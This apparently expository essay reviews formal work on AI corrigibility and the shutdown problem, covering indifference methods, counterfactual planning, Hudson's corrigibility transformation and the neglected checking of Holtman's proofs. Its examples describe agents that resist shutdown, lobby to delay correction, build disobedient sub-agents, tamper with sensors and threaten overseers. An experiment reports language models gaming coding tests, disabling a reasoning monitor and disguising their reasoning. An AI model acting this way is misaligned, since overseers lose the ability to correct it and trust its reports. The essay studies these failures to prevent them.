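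We can check the match by adding up the rewards. From the start, the planner expects 185.6 from 25 steps of petrol cars. The agent with the correction term that Holtman designed in 2019 expects 93.7 from six steps of petrol cars. The press is worth 173.0 to it when it comes, or 91.9 when discounted to the start, which brings its total to 185.6 as well. The correction term exactly makes up the difference in value between the agent's actual future and the one in the planning world.

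Now suppose each agent can lobby in the first step, which delays the press or upload by one step:

| Agent | Value of working honestly | Value of lobbying once |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 139.7 | 143.0 |
| Correction term of 2019 | 185.6 | 183.6 |
| Counterfactual planner | 185.6 | 183.6 |

### Is the planner equivalent to the indifference agent?

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* goes further than this one example and states that the terminal design produces exactly the same behaviour as the 2020 agent with the balancing term. Holtman gives no separate proof, but the claim follows from a property he had already proved, that the 2020 agent always acts like an agent with only the current payload. The rerouted planning world describes just such an agent. The argument needs these conditions:

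- The terminal correctly records each change of payload, since the balancing term depends on comparing the old payload with the new one.
- Both agents use the same predictions. The theorem assumes the true probabilities, whereas the planner uses L.
- Both settle ties between equally good actions in the same way.
- The signal inside the computer affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If a device in the factory reacted to the signal directly, the 2020 agent would take the effects of future signals into account and the planner would not.

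Under these conditions, the two designs are the same solution in different forms. The new form is easier to check, because a reader can see in the diagram that future uploads don't reach the reward nodes, whereas the earlier result needed a proof by induction. But the planner has the same faults as the earlier agent.

One of these concerns the machines the planner builds. Given the earlier choice between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when people press the button, the planner builds the disobedient one, because in the planning world the press has no effect on the agent but still affects the obedient machine. The 2019 agent made the same choice when it had only the correction term.

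The 2019 agent had a motive to protect its own shutdown goal that the counterfactual planning agent lacks, so the two are not equivalent in this respect. Because its reward function was part of the modelled world, the 2019 agent could foresee that damage to the function would change its later behaviour. In the planning world, the agent keeps choosing the best actions whatever happens to its computer. If the agent can gain one petrol car by using a part from the stop button's circuit, the plan shows a gain of 2 and no loss.

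Builders therefore have to protect the planner's computer by other means. Holtman repeats the capped rewards and guarded zones of 2020 and adds a trap. Suppose tampering with the production figures could yield at most 200. The builders set up a button that yields 250, inside a zone with a penalty of 300 for detected entry, and put larger penalties on the zones around the computer and the production sensor. If an agent with limited resources finds an easy way to fool all the zone sensors, it will go for the button first, and pressing it triggers an interlock that stops the machine. The planning world doesn't contain that interlock, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

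### An oracle that predicts a world without its answer

Holtman applied the same method to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions about the future. If an oracle earns reward for being right, it can prefer self-fulfilling answers. Suppose people ask whether there will be a run on a bank. If the oracle's screen shows "yes", frightened customers cause a run with probability 0.99. If it shows "no", the probability of no run is 0.9. An oracle that plans factually answers "yes" because that answer is more likely to turn out right.

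In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove this motive. A device occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle answers as if this will happen every time. The wristband robot that acted as if a human would check every ID worked on the same principle.

Holtman moved the erasures into the planning world. Everyone in that world always sees a blank screen, so the oracle's answer can affect only its score. If the chance of a run with a blank screen is 0.1, "yes" scores 0.1 on average and "no" scores 0.9, so the oracle answers "no". If the chance were 0.7, it would answer "yes", even if the warning then led people to prevent the run. Someone asking about risks would want that answer.

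Real erasures give the learning system data on how people react to a blank screen. This version gives up that advantage, so L has to predict a situation that never occurs. Holtman suggests using the times when people read answers to unrelated questions, which tell them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. Armstrong and O'Rorke had also noted that people who see a blank screen might consult a second oracle. The first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

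### What the edits leave in place

A planner doesn't prepare for a correction, even one it can predict. Like the 2019 agent, it may build petrol equipment just before people upload the electric goal and then never use that equipment, because the petrol goal continues in the planning world and the equipment is useful there. The flexibility penalties Holtman proposed in 2020 can preserve the equipment a new goal will need, but they don't make the agent plan for the new goal.

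The edits also leave the agent with indirect motives to interfere with the stop button. In the planning world, a paperclip agent may consider threatening to kill people unless they help it. L represents people as they really are, and they are harder to threaten while they can reach a stop button, so the agent may plan to block access to the button first. Holtman argues that this motive disappears if the overseers would win every race to the button. If the agent has a good chance of winning, either its expected reward exceeds the ceiling and the interlock stops it before it acts, or the agent has become unsafe.

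The lobbying in the 2020 simulations has the same kind of cause. People in the planning world attack a factory that ignores their upload, so the agent delays the upload to delay the attack. Rerouting doesn't help because the attack lowers the rewards by damaging equipment, not through the signal.

Builders could also edit the people's situation in the planning world. If L represents physical objects in a readable form, builders could delete some of the people's real weapons from that world, so that the agent can't plan against those weapons. Holtman compares an emergency stop button on the terminal to such an invisible weapon.

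All these designs also depend on L being right about situations the agent has never observed. After a real press, the machine does nothing, so its record contains no example of a machine that keeps working with the button pressed. The record fits a model in which commands would still have worked after a press equally as well as one in which the factory stops responding. Under the second model, a press ends all production in the planning world, so the agent again has a motive to prevent it.

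Holtman's standard for a good model rules this out, because it requires L to be approximately right for every combination of state and action, observed or not. He discusses a related failure, in which L bases its predictions on a model of the computer instead of on the agent's commands. To avoid it, he relies on learning systems that favor simpler models, helped by occasional random actions. Random actions don't help when the button has been pressed, because a stopped machine doesn't take any. They are also dangerous, since one might damage an interlock.

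Even with a perfect model, the motive returns if the real button cuts the power to the assembly line. L then correctly predicts that the line stops after a press, and the planning world includes this effect because the line is part of the agent's surroundings. The button therefore has to work inside the computer, by changing the commands it sends. If people also expect to cut the power, the agent has a reason to stop them.

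## Do the results hold for learning systems, and what have later formal studies found?

Holtman's 2019 and 2020 theorems cover agents that know the true probabilities and maximise a written reward function. The 2021 planner learns its model of the world, but its builders still write the goal and decide which part of the diagram represents the stop button. In an online discussion that year, Alexander Turner, one of the designers of attainable utility preservation, doubted that builders could do either reliably for an advanced system.

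### What counts as a press?

Turner's test case was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones and maximises an explicit utility function. Suppose its off switch is an input that changes from 0 to 1 when a button goes down. The input reads 1 whether people press the button or a rock falls on it. Turner asked how the builders could direct the agent to the worlds where people press the button.

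Holtman replied that his design doesn't need to distinguish between a person and a rock pressing the button, because any press should stop the agent. He didn't trust a learned system to make that distinction correctly in every future emergency, and he accepted that a rock might occasionally cause an inconvenient stop. He added that existing AI systems routinely read simple binary inputs.

This is a good answer for the button itself, because the theorems refer only to the signal and a rock doesn't affect them. But other parts of the design refer to things that are much harder to identify. The shutdown goal, and therefore the floor under the shutdown score, depends on identifying petrol cars and running assembly lines. A rule about sub-agents depends on identifying which machines the agent has created. A learned model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to any of these things.

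Holtman also warned that if an agent rebuilds its whole reasoning system, its new concepts may no longer match the ones people used to write its goal. He advised against building such a system, barring massive breakthroughs. That is sensible, but it leaves out some of the successors that requirement 4 was meant to cover.

### Lower risk instead of certainty

For learned models that nobody can interpret, Holtman proposed testing the system under certain conditions and then keeping it under those conditions. Turner objected that people might not survive the tests of a very capable system, and asked whether keeping its surroundings the same would mean pausing the world forever.

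Holtman answered with the example of a paperclip factory, whose builders confine the agent to the factory and keep out intruders and radically new technology. They use physical barriers, overseers willing to use a kill switch, automatic interlocks, and design measures such as penalties and counterfactual planning. None of these is certain to work, and Holtman promised only a low residual risk. He had worked in safety engineering and said the field makes progress this way.

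The reply is convincing for a factory but weaker for a system whose work takes it outside any fence, such as an assistant that reads web pages and sends messages for its users. It also makes safety depend much more on the barriers and less on the theorem. In the 2019 design, the barriers had to make tampering slightly worse than not tampering for an agent with no motive to resist correction. Here they also have to restrain an agent whose motives nobody can verify.

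### When there is no reward function to correct

Turner's other objection was that AI built with current methods would be much messier than AIXI, with no explicit utility function to maximise. This affects the correction term f_c directly, because calculating it requires the value of the agent's situation under both the normal goal and the shutdown goal. A network trained with a reward function does not necessarily use one when it acts.

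Holtman described his agent model as a specification for building a machine, not as a theory that predicts how machines behave. The theorem therefore applies to any machine that meets the specification, but it can't be used to determine whether a trained network does. He also acknowledged that a learner such as AIXI can make prediction mistakes that the agent in his proofs cannot make by definition, and that these mistakes can weaken the safety layer.

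Builders could instead put the correction into the training signal, as Orseau and Armstrong did for Sarsa. The trained system might then learn to leave the button alone, but builders would have to run experiments to find out whether it had.

### When the agent cannot see everything

The agents in Holtman's proofs observe the complete state of the world, including what the people near the button are doing, but real sensors miss some of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke allowed for incomplete observation, since their agent's only information is its own history of observations and actions.

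A standard technique closes part of the gap by treating the agent's beliefs about the world as the state. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) uses it to extend a newer theorem to partial observation in a few lines, provided the agent can observe its own goal. Holtman's proofs could probably be extended in the same way if the agent can observe the button's signal.

But under partial observation, a press also gives the agent information. Suppose people press the button when they notice a fault that the agent's sensors miss. An agent that pursued the normal goal forever could use the press as a warning and repair the fault, so it would gain from an early press. The corrected agent acts like that agent until the press, so it too would have a reason to make the press happen sooner, which would violate requirement 3.

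### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) used one framework to analyse two indifference methods, a new algorithm of their own, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what a human wants by watching them. Their model has two features that the 2015 model lacked: U, the human overseer's true utility, and S, which records whether the system and all its sub-agents have really shut down, rather than whether the agent tried to obey.

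The agent first makes a decision, then the human makes a request H (H = 0 is a request for shutdown), then the agent makes a second decision, and S and U follow. In their example, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations can steer the user away from ending the chat, or open a new window after the user has ended it.

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets these conditions:

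- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system and its sub-agents are certain to shut down on request. The "do" means that we set the request by hand in the model, so the condition also covers requests that the human would never really make.
- **Vigilance:** The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
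- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Any such policy has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the system obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The policy's expected utility is therefore no lower than that of always shutting down, which caution requires to be at least zero. Carey's thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, states the same guarantee for an obedient and cautious system with a vigilant overseer.

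Vigilance requires more than indifference, because an indifferent agent has no reason to report a fault to its overseers, even though it has no reason to hide one. But the definition still permits some manipulation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human need not stop it as long as the total effect is good.

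### What they prove about utility indifference

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy. "Weakly" means that the system obeys every request people really make, though perhaps not requests they would never make. The proof needs these conditions:

1. Every first decision that is best for the normal goal, given no request to shut down, leaves the human vigilant.
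2. After any such decision, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Under every policy, both a request and the absence of one have some chance of occurring.
4. Every policy is cautious.

The first two conditions assume much of what a designer would want to prove. On the building site described earlier, the agent picked machines that ignored the button because those machines yielded 10 instead of 9.99. After that choice, no later decision can shut everything down, so the second condition fails. The third condition fails in Holtman's car factory, where the agent knows for certain when the press will come. Carey and Everitt themselves note that such an agent may build sub-agents that cannot be corrected.

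Their result doesn't settle whether the later repairs work, because they analyse the 2015 compensation formula, which takes its expectation conditional on nobody pressing the button. They credit this formula to Armstrong and O'Rourke as well as to Soares and colleagues, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward has no such condition. They cite Holtman's 2019 design once, in a list of indifference proposals, and later say that no algorithm so far meets all the criteria of Soares and colleagues. They don't discuss the floor he had added to deal with equipment and sub-agents. They report that earlier work, including a 2021 paper they wrote with three colleagues, established the basic claim behind all these methods, that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the instruction.

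An agent with the betting defect can also meet the definition. In the earlier gamble with the mechanical arm, if shutdown is worth 0, the agent that gambles obeys every press, harms nobody and earns 6 on average. It is therefore shutdown instructable, although a safe choice would have earned 10. Shutdown instructability guarantees only that people end up no worse off than zero.

### Preparing for a press without seeking one

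*Human Control* gives a more favourable result for causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor described in 2016. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

In the first half of the sum, we set the button to "not pressed" by hand, and in the second half we set it to "pressed". The agent's actions don't affect either setting, so it gains nothing by influencing the people who can press the button, but it still has to plan for both cases.

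On the building site, obedient machines score 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and disobedient ones score 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent builds the obedient ones. In the gamble, setting the button by hand overrides the arm. The gamble is worth 6 and the safe choice 10, and the two are worth the same after shutdown, so the agent makes the safe choice. The same formula handles both examples on which the 2015 design failed.

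Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference yields full shutdown instructability under weaker conditions. An obedient policy must still exist, but the agent's best first decision for the normal goal no longer has to preserve its ability to obey. They still assume that the resulting policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant, and they warn that the method doesn't make the agent inform people properly.

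The agent sacrifices some normal performance to prepare for shutdown, because it gives full weight to both the case where the button is pressed and the case where it isn't, however unlikely a press is. If a precaution reduces normal reward by 1 and improves the shutdown score by 2, the agent takes it even when the chance of a press is one in a million. Armstrong's causal counterfactual, with its two rare quantum events, led to the same over-preparation. Yudkowsky and Taylor's earlier objection also applies, since the agent must plan for people who want to stop it even though the button remains unpressed.

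In a causal diagram, causal indifference removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the button but keeps the one from the button to the agent's later behaviour. Holtman's planning world keeps the first arrow and removes the second, so the planner has no reason to prepare for a stop.

### Is exact indifference a lucky coincidence?

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published three theorems about agents that would interfere with a shutdown button. He built on the theorems of Soares and colleagues but replaced their two utility functions with general conditions on preferences. An important condition is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either outcome would make the agent prefer that one.

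His first theorem concerns situations where the agent can influence only the probability that the button is pressed. If the agent prefers either outcome, it will try to prevent or cause a press, so to be safe in such situations it must have no preference between them.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather make 11 cars than 10. If it is indifferent between shutdown and making 10 cars, it must prefer making 11 cars to shutdown. A useful agent distinguishes many levels of success, and it can be indifferent between shutdown and only one of them.

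According to the third theorem, patient agents will accept a loss now to influence a later press, and more patient agents will accept a larger loss. For example, if avoiding a press five steps from now is worth 10, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would give up as much as 5.9 today, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 9.5.

If the shutdown value is fixed, an agent is therefore exactly indifferent only by coincidence, as the tuned rewards in Holtman's factory also showed. A correction term avoids this by recalculating the compensation for each situation. Thornley explained that such an agent violates one of his conditions, which forbids a preference between two options from depending on a third. Offered a choice between shutdown and staying on for a utility of 1, the agent is indifferent. If it can also stay on for a utility of 2, the compensation rises to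 match, and the agent now prefers shutdown to staying on for a utility of 1.

A reader replied that the corrected agent still chooses among its ordinary options like a consistent maximiser with one odd belief about the button. That seems right, so the violation is not a practical defect in itself. The theorems do not rule out this exception, and whether it is fragile depends on how the agent computes the compensation.

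In the car factory, the value of continuing under the normal goal was 173.0 at the time of the press. If the compensation is 2% too low, the press is worth only 169.5, and the agent would give up a petrol car, worth 2, to prevent it. If an agent uses the same estimate to plan its work and to calculate its compensation, the errors cancel. In a trained system with two separate estimates, they may not. Holtman's planner is more robust to this kind of error because it doesn't use compensation.

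Another reader suggested dividing the agent's utility by the probability that it stays on, so that a higher risk of shutdown no longer reduces its expected utility. Thornley found the idea promising but advised checking it against the problems of the 2015 design. It shares one of those problems if the button press can depend on the outcome. In the gamble with the arm, the agent stays on with probability 0.3, so the prize of 20 becomes 20 ÷ 0.3 = 66.7, and the gamble is worth 0.3 × 66.7 = 20, the same inflated value that the 2015 agent gave it.

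Thornley shared Turner's worry about trained systems, noting that nobody can yet specify an agent's utility function precisely enough to add a correction that changes with the probability of shutdown. He preferred to look for conditions on preferences that training could instil, and his theorems led him towards agents with incomplete preferences, which don't have to balance shutdown against anything.

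### Paying the agent before the correction

Of the later designs, Hudson's is the closest to a corrective reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and includes experiments on trained systems. According to its lay summary, there had been no reliable way to specify a goal that allows updates without hurting performance.

The construction starts from any goal G with a reward function and a discount factor, and proceeds as follows:

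1. Give the agent the option, with every action, of refusing any update to its goal that arrives through an authorised channel. Refusing must be free.
2. For each action, predict Q, the total discounted reward under G if the agent takes that action, refuses updates and goes on pursuing G.
3. Reward the agent with Q for the action it selects, whether or not it refuses updates, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts them.
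4. Set the discount factor of the new goal to zero, so that the agent cares only about this immediate reward, and pay it before the action takes effect.

For instance, suppose an agent in a grid heads for a target and must cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. It can first detour to a button that disables the signal. If the agent refuses shutdown, the direct route is worth 24 and the detour is worth 19. Under the original goal, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown is worth 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, so the agent refuses shutdown, or takes the detour if it can't refuse. With a bonus of 8, the direct route is worth 24 with refusal and 32 with acceptance, while the detour is worth 19 with refusal and 27 with acceptance, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

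When the goal changed, Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the agent a reward of V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h), so that its total equalled what it would have earned under the old goal. Hudson gives the agent that hypothetical value in advance, at every step, and doesn't need to subtract the value of the new goal because an agent with a discount factor of zero doesn't count it. Hudson's bonus, like Armstrong's ε, turns indifference into a preference. But it rewards the agent for accepting the change, whereas Armstrong's agent kept a share of whatever it would earn under the new goal.

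This agent values the gamble with the arm at its true 6, since Q assumes that a press has no effect. The proofs also rest on assumptions much like Holtman's. The reward must not depend on which goal the agent holds, as in his condition C2, and two agents that take the same action must bring about the same events, as in C3. Hudson likewise asks builders to attach at least a small penalty to disrupting the update channel, because the agent isn't otherwise deterred from disrupting it.

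Some of the weaknesses also recur. If people would attack a machine that refused an update, Q includes the damage, and the agent may have a reason to prevent the attack, as in Holtman's 2020 simulation. Modelling refusal as harmless to the agent excludes this problem by assumption. The basic version also does nothing to make the agent keep its new goal. Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue G from the next step onwards, so switching back to G changes nothing in the calculation, and a tiny gain would be enough to justify the switch.

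The method extends to sub-agents and successors by letting the agent also refuse updates on behalf of the machines it builds. An obedient machine is then worth as much to it as a disobedient one, and a penalty larger than any possible difference in Q rules out actions that create agents that resist correction. In the earlier choice between two car-making machines, both would be worth 20, so the penalty would lead the agent to choose the obedient one. This improves on Holtman's fixed floor, which could give the agent a reason to hasten the press. But someone has to list the forbidden actions in advance. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests, as a rough start, forbidding any action that trains a neural network on a goal that resists correction.

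### What happened in the experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in a larger version of the grid, with one authorised shutdown tile and one unauthorised one. Each could be disabled with its own button. The right behaviour was to disable only the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the other. With both tiles active at the start, 64 training runs per method gave these results:

| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the authorised tile | Reached the target |
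|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% | 88% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 11% | 86% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 11% | 86% |
| Refusal impossible | 0% | 63% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% | 11% |

The signal came only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. Soares and colleagues had predicted that an ideal agent forced to obey a signal would try to stop it from coming, and the fourth row shows a learning system doing this.

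In a second grid, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision caused it to be updated to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted 98% of updates, compared with 5% for the standard agent. Agents given a large reward for updates accepted 96%, but they often walked past ripe fruit to reach the supervised fruit and get themselves updated. The reward gave them a reason to cause the correction, which requirement 3 forbids.

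The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it in 1.0% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92.2% of cases, which fits the aim, since the construction makes a goal correctable without improving it.

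This is encouraging evidence that the construction can work outside a proof. But the language models received the goal only as a description in the prompt, and they may have treated it as a request to leave the monitor alone. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to give a more robust result, but leaves testing this for later work.

The experiments don't test Holtman's designs or Armstrong's corrective reward. Hudson cites *Safely Interruptible Agents* but none of Armstrong's papers on indifference, and gives Holtman's 2020 paper one sentence. Hudson writes there that Holtman's approach has much the same difficulty as *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which works only if the modelled world contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. This is right about the agent, whose fixed container Holtman's 2020 model leaves outside the world, but wrong about the signal from the terminal,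 which the model includes. Holtman's 2019 model, which Hudson doesn't cite, also includes the reward function.

### What does "the first complete solution" cover?

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and it does not use indifference. In this game, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. Neither the human nor the assistant sees the whole situation.

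The assistant has five utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that a lower utility can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first utility and acting at once scores −1, a weighted difference of 20. Truthfulness, reversibility and the task can together favour acting at once by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so the assistant waits.

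Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single round meets every requirement except the one about sub-agents, which doesn't arise there. The third utility covers honesty, which indifference methods leave out. But saying nothing scores as well as saying only true things, so the assistant still has no reason to warn anyone. The assistant also seeks approval for everything it does, which is a narrow reading of the requirement that it otherwise pursue its normal goal.

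The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires the margins between the weights to exceed all the reward that could follow later. If we work through the inequalities, we find that the weights can meet this condition only if the discount factor is below 1/11, which means a reward one step away counts for less than a tenth as much as a reward now. Holtman's factory used a discount factor of 0.9. The theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with time. With a discount factor just under 1/11, it multiplies the errors in learning and planning by more than 2.5 billion after ten rounds.

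Sub-agents obey because, by definition, the action that creates them copies the five utilities into them. If an attacker overwrites the utilities, the guarantee no longer holds, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an altered agent will ever misbehave. Holtman had excluded the Unstoppable Weasel for a similar reason.

"Complete" therefore means that the paper offers a way to meet each of the five requirements within this game. Holtman had made the same claim for his own model six years earlier, but the paper doesn't cite him. For utility indifference, it cites Armstrong's 2010 report but not Armstrong and O'Rourke's later version. According to the paper, utility indifference doesn't ensure that an agent is honest or that new agents inherit its safety.

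## Why did so few people check these claims?

Several well-known researchers commented on Holtman's first paper between 2019 and 2024, and most of them doubted it. The doubters acknowledged that they had read none of it, only six pages, less than half, or as much as they could in an hour or two. None of these discussions produced a full check of the proofs.

### How the papers reached their readers

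Few people had any obligation to check this work. Holtman released his 2019 and 2021 papers as preprints, which authors post online without peer review, and only his short 2020 paper appeared at a conference. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on indifference methods was also a preprint. Carey and Everitt's paper was peer reviewed for the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, but its proofs concern the 2015 formula, so the referees had no reason to examine Holtman's proofs.

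Holtman announced the 2019 paper, his first on AI safety, in his first post on LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place. He had a PhD in software design and had been an experimental physicist, a negotiator of technical standards, an internet privacy advocate and a systems architect in an industrial research lab. He had quit his job to live on his savings for a while, and he chose AI safety because some of its open problems seemed to suit mathematical techniques he liked.

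The most substantial reply came from a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that turn out to pursue goals of their own. This reader first thought Holtman was defending an agent whose goal concerns only abstract mathematics, but most of Holtman's paper is about a different agent it describes. After a closer look, the reader recognised the correction term and doubted that such corrections would scale up to what they wanted from corrigibility. They also thought Holtman assumed far too much control over which utility function a trained system ends up with. They preferred myopic agents, which care only about their reward within the current episode of their task. Holtman answered that nobody knew how to make a myopic agent pass its myopia on to its successors.

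Another commenter, who hadn't read the paper, warned that one of its abbreviations already meant something else. Nobody in the discussion reported checking a proof or running the simulator.

### An argument about an abstract

In 2021, Holtman posted a survey of what people had meant by "corrigibility". He mentioned that newer agent designs provably met more of the 2015 requirements, and linked to his own paper as an example. Yudkowsky joined the discussion partly over who had coined the word. Holtman had credited Robert Miles, but Yudkowsky remembered coining it himself. After seeing a Facebook comment from May 2014 in which Miles proposed "Corrigible Reasoning", Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the name.

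He also commented on the linked paper, which he had never seen before and hadn't had a chance to look at, though it had been online since August 2019. He said he would be very surprised if it lived up to its abstract, and told readers not to take such "very large claims" at face value without a lot of careful looking. Taken literally, his comment was a call for someone to study the paper in detail, but the closest anyone came was a reader who liked it and asked Holtman about his notation and definitions.

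Turner agreed with Yudkowsky about the abstract. He had about half an hour, in which he read about six pages to check that he wasn't far off and then wrote his reply. He suspected that Holtman had proved a formal property and given it the name of a much broader one. In his own work on power-seeking, Turner writes the formal quantity as POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense. He added that a layer that really kept any agent with any goal from getting in people's way would be an absolute breakthrough, and he did not expect one paper to deliver that.

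Holtman found it curious that two people had objected before reading the paper. He guessed that MIRI's writing had led people to hope for mathematics that removes all risk, so any theorem with conditions would disappoint them. He pointed out that the abstract limits the result to "non-hostile universes" and that much of the paper is about what happens when the result's conditions fail. He also agreed that Turner's narrower description of the result was broadly correct, and asked why anyone would have expected more.

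Turner stood by his complaint. He said he was judging the abstract, not the paper's contributions, and that the abstract read like a claim about how real systems would behave after release.

Turner had a point. Holtman stated his main condition, but he also wrote that the layer "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", and his equivalence theorem covers only two of the five requirements. But nobody could have learned that from six pages. The discussion moved on to whether a rock might fall on a button and whether builders could survive their own tests.

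### A prize for a problem he thought mostly solved

In November 2022, AI Alignment Awards was offering $100,000 in prizes for work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. Holtman commented under the announcement that the technical problem of corrigibility was mostly solved. When a reader asked for links, he posted an annotated list of papers, including Armstrong's and his own.

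The reader who had asked for the list read less than half of the 2019 paper before replying. The reader wrote that it would be a big deal if Holtman had solved the version of the problem that MIRI had failed to solve, but that this was a toy problem and "mostly solved" was misleading about real systems. The reader also asked what was wrong with MIRI's impossibility results. Holtman answered that there were no such results, since the 2015 paper shows only that one approach fails. He blamed that paper for starting a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard.

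A second reader, who also doubted that the problem was solved, had time for only one paper and asked which result was strongest. Holtman recommended *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. He estimated that corrigibility in the 2015 sense would add little or nothing to the engineering needed for current AI systems, as long as builders avoided certain kinds of reinforcement learning.

The contest drew 118 submissions. The organisers gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Thornley's theorems about preferences and shutdown grew out of an entry, and he built them on the theorems in the original 2015 paper. So at least one entrant made real progress by going back to that paper.

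### "Holtman's neglected result"

In 2023, people argued about the 2019 paper on Twitter, and some began to call it "Holtman's neglected result". On LessWrong, someone who found it exciting asked for a technical summary, because the paper was 35 pages long and they couldn't find one.

A commenter then spent an hour or two on the paper and posted an account of the simulated factory and the correction term in cleaner notation. It was a serious attempt, but the commenter mistook Holtman's term for the one in the 2015 paper and concluded that it should have the same problems. Holtman's term differs in exactly the way that removes the bad bets. The commenter then skimmed the section on the penalty for losing shutdown equipment, decided that this penalty upset the balance, and concluded that the paper doesn't solve corrigibility.

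Holtman agreed with some of this summary and disputed the part about the penalty. He wrote that he couldn't fully blame the world for neglecting a paper with so much dense mathematics, but he was more upset that people had neglected the two easier papers that followed. He was deep in a project on European AI policy and had no time for these discussions. He said that whether corrigibility was solved depended on which kind of corrigibility and which kind of "solved" people meant, and that he might well agree with those who considered some versions unsolved.

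### An hour in January 2024

On 21 January 2024, johnswentworth published a proposal for the shutdown problem. He aimed to overcome the obstacles MIRI found in 2015, and his post doesn't mention Holtman. LessWrong welcomed "a return to the problems of yore" in its notice featuring the post.

johnswentworth had never seen Holtman's paper when a reader asked whether he knew that Holtman had already solved the problem. After about an hour with it, he thought it basically didn't work and strongly expected to find a mistake in one of the proofs, though he hadn't untangled the notation enough to say where. He also complained that Holtman kept adding patches as he discovered new failures, which seemed to johnswentworth a poor way to find a solution that holds up in unforeseen conditions. His other complaint was that Holtman hadn't gone back to explain in simple terms why the proof works. johnswentworth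 had spent tens of minutes tracing definitions before he saw that the agent acts as if it will pursue its normal goal forever, which could have been obvious from the start.

The reader defended Holtman's work at length and found the proof intuitive. He or she called it wasteful at best to start the field over as if nobody had made progress since 2015. But johnswentworth didn't want to spend "a day or two" simplifying a paper he expected to be wrong, and suggested that an enthusiast do it.

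They did agree on a test that would take less work. He would describe a small world in which he thought the design would fail, and the reader would program it and report back. He proposed the choice between two car-making machines described earlier, but the exchange ends without a result. A few lines of arithmetic confirm his main prediction but not the one he was less sure of.

This reader also came closest to checking the simulations independently. Holtman had written his simulator in Awk, a language for processing text files. The reader had started to rewrite it in TypeScript, which is more readable, but had not finished at the time.

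### Did Armstrong get a closer reading?

Armstrong is a useful comparison because he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and co-wrote the 2015 paper. If readers neglected Holtman mainly because he was an outsider, they would presumably have examined Armstrong's repairs more carefully.

Researchers cited Armstrong more often, but their citations show little sign of close reading. Carey and Everitt credited Armstrong and O'Rourke with the 2015 formula, which the pair had replaced with their corrective reward. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in a draft on a rival approach, discussed utility indifference as it stood in 2015 and cited Armstrong's 2017 paper with a "see also". He objected that the method handles only shutdown and needs new adjustments for every other change of goal. Armstrong's later work and Holtman's input terminal had both removed that limit. Holtman pointed this out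 for his own design in a comment on the draft, and asked Goldstein to add Armstrong's missing name to the 2015 paper's author list.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the most extensive later treatment of corrigibility, a series of posts proposing to train AI systems to have corrigibility as their only goal. In the first post, *0. CAST* (2024), he names Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Turner as major influences, but not Armstrong or Holtman. He does link to Holtman's 2019 announcement and list three of Armstrong's essays. When a reader asked about Armstrong, Harms said he had read the essays but hadn't found them central or lasting enough to need a full response. In his review of earlier work, he called utility indifference a dead end and skipped the details.

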